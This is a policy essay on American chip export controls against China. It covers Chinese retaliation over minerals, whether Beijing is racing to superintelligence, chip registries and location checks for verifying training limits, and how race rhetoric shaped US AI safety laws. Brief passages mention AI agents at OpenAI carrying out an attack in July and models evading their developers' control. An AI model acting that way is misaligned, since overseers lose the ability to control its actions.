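"Bad lock-in" means a lasting harmful order, such as a global dictatorship. The ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, whose institute favours the halt, so the exact labels should carry little weight. But the ratings separate dangers that the lead-time argument tends to merge. A dominant American project would make misuse less likely than light regulation would, because fewer people would have access to the best models. Barnett and Scher don't expect it to reduce the danger of losing control.

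Others question how long a lead lasts. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the gap between American and Chinese systems on some tests shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and argues that it makes no sense to give up lasting safeguards for an advantage that disappears in months. This is a good objection to racing by cutting regulation, but a weaker one to Amodei's proposal, which would use the lead to make room for more regulation. Even a brief lead is worth using for that purpose, and the prospect of losing it is a reason to use it soon.

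Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of these, anyone should assume that the United States will still control it. Amodei could answer that a democracy is at least more likely to notice the problem and act on it. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence for that, although the president's reply to Amodei's essay is evidence against it.

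Defenders' better answer to all these critics is that withholding chips isn't the same as racing. A country can refuse to sell China chips and still build its own AI slowly. The blogger thezvi takes roughly this position in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, where he agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to an aggressively adversarial framing. In the race model's terms, he wants the longer lead without the extra enmity. Rendall and colleagues, however, seem to treat controls as part of racing, since they cite the H200 decision as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently raced.

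Their own proposals are mostly compatible with the controls. They want countries to share solutions to alignment, because no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. They note that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Washington could likewise share alignment methods while still restricting chip exports. The analogy is imperfect because some methods for making an AI follow instructions also make it a better product, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

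The case for the controls depends a good deal on whether China is racing towards superintelligence. If the claim that it doesn't yet appear to be racing is right, China is a cautious follower that the United States could provoke into recklessness. The controls look much better if China is already racing.

### If superintelligence isn't close

The argument for extending the American lead depends on something decisive happening while the lead lasts. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that strict controls might have made sense if superintelligence was a few years away and would give the winner a permanent advantage, as many in Washington believed after ChatGPT. If progress levels off instead, it argues, the controls shut American companies out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese chipmakers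 replace them, without protecting a decisive advantage.

The reasoning is sound, and people on the other side largely accept it. Brookings quotes a January 2026 article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman ask whether AI will "accelerate toward superintelligence" or level off. If superintelligence is achievable and China is racing at full speed, they would tighten the controls as far as the government can enforce them.

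The disagreement is about the facts, and later events have counted against the Brookings commentary. In February 2026 it claimed that AI had "hit a wall", with only modest gains on some tests. Within four months Amodei could point to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills had alarmed governments and banks. In September he wrote that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. Amodei has a stake in this claim because he runs Anthropic, but the summer's incidents at OpenAI also involved abilities that earlier systems didn't have.

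Fast progress in 2026 doesn't prove that superintelligence is near. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates of the time remaining have since become much shorter, though they still differ by decades.

Controls affect the balance sooner than one might expect. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, then chips less than a year old make up

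$$\frac{3.3 - 1}{3.3} \approx 70\%$$

of it at any time. A country that loses access to new chips falls behind within a year or so, unless it can make, rent or smuggle its own supply. The effect also fades as China's own factories expand, and by the late 2030s it may not need foreign chips at all.

The controls therefore gain the most time if dangerous AI systems arrive between about 2027 and the early 2030s. If they arrive much later, the United States will have used up its leverage early, and American developers will have to find some other way to make time for caution. If they arrive sooner, the American lead is already about as large as it will get, and tightening the rules matters less than persuading the leading companies to use the months they have.

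## Whether the controls made rivalry worse and agreement harder

In the race model, chip controls can backfire by making Chinese leaders fear an American victory more. Nobody can measure that fear, but comparing the dates of the controls with those of Beijing's retaliation, its AI plans and its talks with Washington rules out some of the simpler explanations.

### The charge of containment

Sullivan said in 2022 that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the lead itself was the aim, and that no promise about military use would restore access to the chips. Beijing would then have a reason to treat AI as a security contest and look for ways to hurt the United States. Washington would take the retaliation as proof of hostility and tighten the controls again. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball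 effect" of this kind and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

In March 2023, five months after the first rule, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". He was describing the whole relationship, not only the chip controls. By then the two countries had also clashed over tariffs, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and a Chinese balloon that the US Air Force had just shot down.

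Officials were more specific about the remote-access rule of November 2026. The foreign ministry called it "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry complained that it departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both ministries objected to lost trade and to American interference in China's dealings with other countries, not to losing a contest for superintelligence.

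Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the rule reflected "domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles" in Washington. If people in Beijing's government share that view, a new control tells them less about American intentions than the containment argument assumes. It is also a convenient view, since blaming factions lets Xi go on dealing with Trump. (Global Times is a state newspaper, so its experts seldom stray far from the official position.)

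The race talk that comes with the controls may do more harm inside China than the controls themselves. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one secondhand remark, but it describes what critics of the race worry about. The participant was complaining about the slogan, which a government could drop while keeping the controls.

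### Minerals for chips

China's first formal response to the October 2022 rule was mild, a complaint to the World Trade Organization that December. The following summer it began to restrict minerals that American companies need.

| Step by the United States or an ally | China's next step | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands restricts chipmaking machines | Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 |
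| 17 October 2023: BIS revises the chip thresholds | Licences for graphite | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: BIS restricts HBM and more equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: Trump announces worldwide tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
| 29 September 2025: BIS extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Much wider rare-earth controls | 10 |
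| 16 November 2026: BIS restricts remote access | Two more months' suspension of the 2024 ban | 8 |

Given the timing, the chip controls almost certainly prompted some of China's limits on mineral exports. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that observers widely saw the December 2024 ban as retaliation for Biden's chip rules. But the April 2025 restrictions followed US tariffs and would probably have come without the chip controls.

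China's restrictions could also do harm. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

China's measures of October 2025 looked a lot like the American ones. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Beijing said it would review case by case any application connected with chips at 14 nanometres or below, or with AI that had potential military uses. China had evidently learned from years of American practice how a country can apply its export law to foreign factories.

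The US chip controls gave China occasions to restrict its own exports, but China already had the means to do so and had been preparing since before the controls began. Japan accused it of withholding rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, and China passed its Export Control Law in 2020.

In November 2025, BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries, and in exchange China suspended both its October measures and the 2024 ban. This is the clearest case of Washington giving up part of its chip policy in a bargain with Beijing. The United States got minerals in return, but the bargain did nothing for AI safety.

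The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with snowballing retaliation. A week after threatening countermeasures, China's commerce ministry extended its suspension of export controls on strategic metals. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). But the ban on supplying American military users stayed in force throughout. The new suspension runs only to 27 January 2027, and the wider trade truce ends on 10 January. China's restraint may therefore reflect its bargaining position that month more than its view of the controls.

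### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China already had ambitions in AI, and saw it as a field of international competition, before the US imposed the controls. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and described AI as "a new focus of international competition".

But leading in AI is a much broader goal than building superintelligence first, and there is good evidence that Beijing has mostly meant the broader goal. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to use AI across the economy and to help the country cope with an ageing population. According to Transformer, it doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party asks what the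 technology can do for its goals "five years from now".

The Chinese government's actions fit this description. It hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, as a state-led push for AGI would require when chips are this scarce. Liang Wenfeng has complained about this dispersion, saying that too many Chinese companies are building the same model. The government also turned away most of the H200s that Chinese companies were eager to buy, which it would hardly have done if it believed the next few years would decide everything.

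Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They also see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The "in public" caveat matters because a secret programme in its early stages would look the same from outside as no programme.

The controls may have produced some of this evidence. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on ever-larger computing clusters wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. China would make many of the same choices whether it lacked the means to race or the desire to. If scarcity is the main reason for those choices, the controls have restrained a race in the short run, and the restraint will weaken as Huawei's output grows.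 The refusal of the H200s is better evidence of what Beijing wants, because those chips were on offer.

Some signs point the other way. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's leadership, that China must master advanced chips and basic software through a national effort. About two months earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, as governments do with people who know secrets. That September Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a certainty and superintelligence as the company's final aim. The five-year plan of March 2026, the state's main planning document, says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", though the phrase is cautious and the Chinese term suggests a general-purpose tool more than a rival to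 human beings.

Späth (2026) writes in *The Great AI Game* that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, the most computing power and the best people will help decide which of them dominates the world. Beijing might not share this view of what is at stake.

China seems to be competing hard in industry, self-sufficiency and military uses of AI, but its government has not yet acted as though superintelligence were close. The controls clearly strengthened its push for self-sufficiency. There is much less evidence that they made it careless about safety. However, the more Chinese leaders come to share many Americans' beliefs about AGI, the more they will resent being denied the chips.

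### What became of the chips when the governments talked about AI

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023, four weeks after BIS had cut off exports of the A800 and H800 to China. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a key architect of the controls, helped lead the American delegation. US officials had told reporters that their technology restrictions were not up for negotiation. China raised them anyway, and afterwards said it had taken a stern position on American "restrictions and suppression" in AI. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the two governments never announced a second round. The dispute over chips may have been one reason, and the approaching American election may have been another.

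Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also discussed chips, and Xi told Biden that a major country should not pursue a "small yard, high fence", which was Sullivan's slogan. Biden made no concessions, and 16 days later BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement, but it had required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to automate the decision to launch.

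In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan. By contrast, it has complained about the chip controls for four years without publicly breaking off AI talks over them.

The US-China AI dialogue of September 2026 did not cover chips. ChinaTechNews, in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), quotes both governments' announcements, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would help with dangers that neither country wants, without requiring either to reveal how many chips it has.

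Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released the remote-access rule, which Bessent's department had helped to write. Bessent then announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred to "any military decisions" at one point and "major military actions" at another. The difference is large for weapons such as drones. Späth points out that a drone in its final dive leaves its operator only fractions of a second to react, and that jamming can cut the connection.

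The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI in general terms, and Washington was slower to publish its own, according to *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a syndicated report on NDTV. Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that remote access "has been curtailed", so the United States had not given up either limit to get the agreement. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said in the same report that the summit would not change America's basic choice to compete.

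The controls have therefore not prevented modest agreements on AI. An agreement to limit training would be much harder to reach, because both countries would have to give something up and China would very likely ask for chips in return.

### How to check a limit on training

If the two governments agreed to stop training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Rendall and colleagues call verification a key issue and doubt that states would necessarily accept the monitoring it needs. Governments could start by tracking chips, because a very large run needs tens of thousands of them and only a few factories can make them.

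A chip registry would work rather like a land register. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity number, and every owner reports where the chip is, when it changes hands and when it goes for scrap. Inspectors then visit data centres and check a random sample. If a fraction $f$ of the registered chips is missing and they look for $n$ of them, the chance that they notice is roughly

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

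If an owner has secretly moved 5 per cent of its chips, 60 checks would reveal it 95 per cent of the time, however big the data centre is.

Location checks, which BIS had suggested in the AI diffusion rule, could replace some of those visits. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. A reply that takes time $t$ means that the chip is no further away than

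$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within 2 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was still near Johor, since a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves nothing, because ordinary networks cause delays. And if someone extracts the key, a cheap device in Johor can answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

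Both methods show only where the chips are. The computing power physically in China, about 1.8 million H100 equivalents by ChinaTalk's estimate, could in theory finish a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in a day and a half, so even a perfect count wouldn't show whether one had taken place. Inspectors would also have to know how the chips were connected and used. In training, thousands of chips usually exchange data for weeks, while serving users needs much less traffic between servers. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from serving users, because most of its work can look the same.

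In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more direct check. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep a record of its training. An inspector could then have a small part of the run repeated and see whether the fingerprints matched. This could confirm that a developer had trained the model it declared, using the declared amount of computation, without publishing the weights. It would not show whether the model was safe, and it would miss a dangerous model that needed fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Better methods will make such models easier to build.

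### The chips that a registry would miss

A registry that began with Nvidia's and AMD's sales could cover the chips China imports legally and those its companies rent abroad, but not smuggled or Chinese-made chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, those supply nearly half of the computing power available to Chinese developers. If gathered in one place, fewer than 7 per cent of the smuggled chips could finish a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in about three months.

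Older chips missing from a registry would be a temporary problem. If the world's computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a registry that covered every new chip would include about 91 per cent of that power after two years. But it would have to cover Huawei's new chips as well as Nvidia's. Washington has no power to register Huawei's, and only Beijing could let inspectors into SMIC's factories.

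That kind of access has a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for years and monitored what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Chip tracking as American politicians usually propose it, for instance in the Chip Security Act, would be one-way, with the United States monitoring other countries.

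China's questions to Nvidia about the H20 matter beyond that one sale, because a chip that proves its location to an American server may also reveal to a possible enemy where China's data centres are. A buyer also can't easily check tens of billions of transistors to confirm that the same feature won't switch the chip off in a crisis. If Beijing responds by banning chips with tracking, its companies will buy more from Huawei, or from smugglers who have disabled the feature, and the registry will cover even fewer chips.

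China would be more likely to accept a system whose hardware both countries could examine, with location servers in countries that both trust. It would presumably also demand to check American data centres, which have about seven times as much computing power as China's. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to let in inspectors from China, the country they most fear will copy their work.

The controls help with verification mainly by giving Washington something to offer. It could sell China chips on condition that they stay in a registry, which would put more of China's computing power on record than an embargo does. In its January 2026 rule, the government took a step towards this by asking buyers to describe their security and name certain remote users, but it mostly wanted money in exchange for the sales. Beijing then refused most of the chips. The offer will become less attractive as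 Huawei's factories expand, so Washington probably has only a few years to try trading chips for inspections.

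## What the competition argument did to AI safety policy in Washington

Trading chips for inspections would mean treating the controls as a safety measure, and American officials have rarely described them that way. They have defended the controls as a way to beat China, which is about the easiest case to make in Washington. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. But companies used the same argument against rules that would have required them to test their models. People worried about AI have reason to ask whether they lost the rest of their agenda by winning the chip controls this way.

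### What passed and what didn't

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the main federal attempt to find out what AI developers were doing. It required companies training a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations to report this to the government, along with the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule for collecting the reports but never finalized it, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

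California's SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities before release and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

| Measure | What it asks of American AI developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from 2022 | No safety tests | In force, often revised |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Report large training runs and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
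| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Test models before release, be able to shut them down | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Took effect January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Much the same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |

The first three rows make it look as though a measure survived if it hurt China and died if it restrained Americans. There is something in this, but legal form also mattered. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, while the chip controls are regulations under a statute. (Even that protection is incomplete, since the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI diffusion rule with a press release.)

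The race argument also contributed less to these two defeats than the people making it imply. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that DeepSeek's R1 showed Trump was right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But DeepSeek released R1 the same day Trump revoked the order, and he had promised to repeal it during his campaign. In California, opponents of SB 1047 warned loudly about China, but Newsom gave a different reason for his veto, writing that a law covering only the largest models could create a false sense of security.

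### The state laws are closer to the fear

The two state laws make it hard to argue, as some people do, that the chip controls are how worry about AI risk became law. No chip rule has wording close to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers cases in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon or evades its developer's control.

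The argument about competition with China evidently makes safety rules harder to pass, but not impossible. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, while companies were still making the argument. The argument also failed in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters of the ban had said that a patchwork of state rules would help China. But in December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

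The state laws are much weaker than the chip controls, though. The maximum fine for breaching SB 53 is $1 million. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of them and much less for the leading developers. Someone who deliberately breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. SB 53 also lets developers decide what their safety plans contain. The chip controls are the most forceful measure that people worried about AI helped to bring about, but the state laws address that worry far more directly.

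### One premise, opposite policies

In *When the Chips are Down* (2026), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors trace how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. One of the four adapted the work into an article for Transformer. The article follows the argument since 2017 through advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying websites and company submissions, and notes what each speaker wanted at the time.

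Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese rivals. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran similar advertisements in 2025, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, and cited the need to beat China even when asking for looser copyright rules on training data. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a claim that one official concluded was a sales pitch.

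Amodei, meanwhile, used the danger of China building powerful AI first as a reason for tighter chip controls.

The article shows convincingly that people with very different aims used the same argument. It offers much weaker evidence that the argument changed any decision, because it collects cases where someone invoked China and doesn't compare them with campaigns where no one did. Zuckerberg's testimony came four years before the chip controls, so the controls can't have created the industry's case against regulation. At most they gave that case more authority, since officials and safety advocates were now also saying that the United States was in a race it had to win.

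The article accepts that some people making the argument believe it. Accounts also differ on where the story came from. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, attributes it largely to governments and policy commentators who see AI as a matter of national security. Ó hÉigeartaigh places more emphasis on who profits. In earlier work quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Both accounts can be partly right, because a company selling to the Pentagon and an official asking for a bigger budget have the same reason to emphasise China.

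Writers on export policy often agree that the winner of the AI race will gain decisive military and economic advantages, but disagree about what winning means. West (2026), in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, asks readers to imagine General Electric and Boeing selling parts for Apollo 11 to the Soviet Union. The Fulcrum's *Overbroad AI Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* expects the same advantages for the winner, but argues that winning includes making American technology the world's standard.

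In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman offers a better historical warning. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. The comparison is worth taking seriously, but those manufacturers could deliver their satellites, whereas Huawei can't yet meet demand at home.

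The two sides cite Huawei's output for opposite purposes. The former congressman says Huawei is flooding the market, having shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Feith, a former technology official on Trump's National Security Council, told Congress in June that Huawei would make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s in the whole year. Much of the difference arises because only Feith's figure adjusts for chip quality.

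Even taken at face value, the race with China is a poor argument against safety testing if the export controls add even a few months to China's delay. Suppose a law held back every new American model for a month of tests while developers kept working on the next one. The American lead in publicly released models would shrink by one month in total, however many models were tested. Someone who believes in the controls can therefore support the tests and still expect a longer lead overall. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and tighter chip controls. The federal government pursued the lead but did not require the tests.

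### Attacks on the advocates

Companies and officials who opposed the controls increasingly attacked the people who wanted them. In spring 2025, Anthropic defended the AI diffusion rule and described smugglers hiding chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". That September, Nvidia tried to discredit a bill in Congress by likening it to the diffusion rule, which it called "doomer science fiction".

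In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors. He has also complained about effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose wealthy donors fund many AI safety groups. In January 2026 he endorsed a social media post blaming "Never Trumpers" and former Democratic staff for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a chip bill that Republican Brian Mast had introduced in the House.

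Amodei replied to Sacks a week after the October attack. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which would make little sense if the aim were to hurt start-ups, and that Anthropic had given up business by refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies. These are good replies to that particular charge, but Anthropic still benefits when its Chinese competitors are short of chips.

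The critics were right that Open Philanthropy had funded part of the network behind the controls. But a donor's beliefs don't affect whether smugglers are moving chips to China, and in December 2026 Jensen Huang admitted under oath that they were. The critics also had interests of their own. Nvidia wanted to sell chips, and according to Transformer, Sacks had invested in several large AI companies.

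People who favoured cooperation with China faced a different accusation. Conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials when he spoke on Capitol Hill alongside two Chinese scientists and called for international AI rules. The head of the Meta-funded group said that American lawmakers calling for regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

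Such attacks give advocates a strong incentive to talk about the Chinese military instead of runaway AI. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", so an advocate asking him to restrict chips would have had good reason not to mention it.

### When winning came to mean selling

The Trump administration kept the goal of beating China but changed what it meant. David Sacks said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By this definition, every customer who turns to Huawei is a loss. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule, the Gulf deals and the H200 licences fit this reasoning, although money and bargaining with Beijing also mattered.

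The change was never complete. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and the export of complete American AI systems to allies, but also called for stronger enforcement of chip controls and broader limits on chipmaking equipment. In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) saw that by April 2026 a three-way standoff among Congress, the White House and the chip industry had replaced earlier agreement.

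On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, a Chinese intelligence asset. BIS released the remote-access rule 18 days later and listed Megaspeed a week after that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal, and Trump's successful campaign to have the Nvidia board reinstate Jensen Huang, strengthened support in both parties for chip bills.

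Officials probably did not write such a complicated rule in 18 days, and several departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced a set of export control bills in April. The scandal therefore probably changed the measures' timing and chances of passage more than their content.

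The government responded more forcefully to suspected spying than to a loss of control over AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July was about as direct a warning of lost control as anyone could expect, and the White House responded with September's voluntary accord. Within weeks of the case of a suspected spy near Nvidia's chief executive, the government issued a binding rule on who may rent chips. Neither event changed the number of chips in China. Public concern about AI may be growing, since more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

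### Writing the controls into law

Congress could make the controls less dependent on the president's idea of winning. Its first serious attempt was the GAIN AI Act, championed by the Republican senator Jim Banks, which would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before anyone could sell them to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the act removed from the annual defence bill in 2025.

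Three bills were in the running for the same defence package a year later:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation and limit remote access to such chips. Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced the Senate version, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026).
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or stock of advanced chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in 2025, and the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster led the House version.
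- The MATCH Act would put pressure on allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Washington would first negotiate with them and then apply its own controls abroad. Negotiators softened a ban on servicing machines already in China, so companies such as ASML would need permission instead.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to approve adding the bills to the defence package, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the bills' chances were good, but the White House could still ask for changes.

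The reports disagree about how long the Blackwell ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent, while Eastland, writing a few days later, says it would last at least 18 months. An 18-month ban could lapse in mid-2028, before the next presidential election. Either version is less of a defeat for Trump than it sounds, because he has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips.

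Nvidia's plan to make customers run tracking software weakens one of the industry's objections, that mandatory tracking is untested and perhaps infeasible. The objection may still apply to tracking mechanisms built into the chip, which are harder to defeat than software that a customer installs.

None of the three bills requires anyone to test a model. The closest federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Democrat Lori Trahan has been rewriting. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would expand incident reporting, require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and the bill is not attached to the defence package. Its prospects improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but Trump can veto it.

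### The reasons senators gave on 3 December

The Senate Banking Committee called its hearing with Huang "Protecting America's AI Advantage". In his opening statement, published by Hendrix, Scott said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He wanted the United States to preserve its "sovereignty and dominance for generations to come". He objected to Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand because this sped up their work on AI models. He gave no sign of thinking that AI models might be dangerous even if Americans controlled them.

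Warren said that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. She then set the subject aside, saying that whatever people thought of AI regulation in general, she hadn't met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

The senators' reported concerns were mainly China's armed forces, smuggling, espionage and corruption. These include a danger of AI, since use by a hostile army is a kind of misuse. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* lists the main subjects of the nearly four-hour hearing, and The Korea Times gives a fuller account. Neither mentions engineered pathogens, terrorists or AI systems escaping control. With an affair and a possible crime to report, journalists could easily have left out a question about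 any of these, but the hearing clearly wasn't about them.

In a series of Senate hearings on AI regulation in 2023 and 2024, China came up as a reason for caution about regulating. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes testimony in which Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects faked media, warned senators against adopting China's rules. Abiri cites a May 2025 hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

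By December 2026 senators were citing China as a reason to regulate exports. Warren carefully separated export controls from AI safety, which suggests why the chip bills had so many supporters. A senator could vote for them without believing that AI is dangerous in itself, so those votes are a poor guide to how many senators would support safety rules for American developers.
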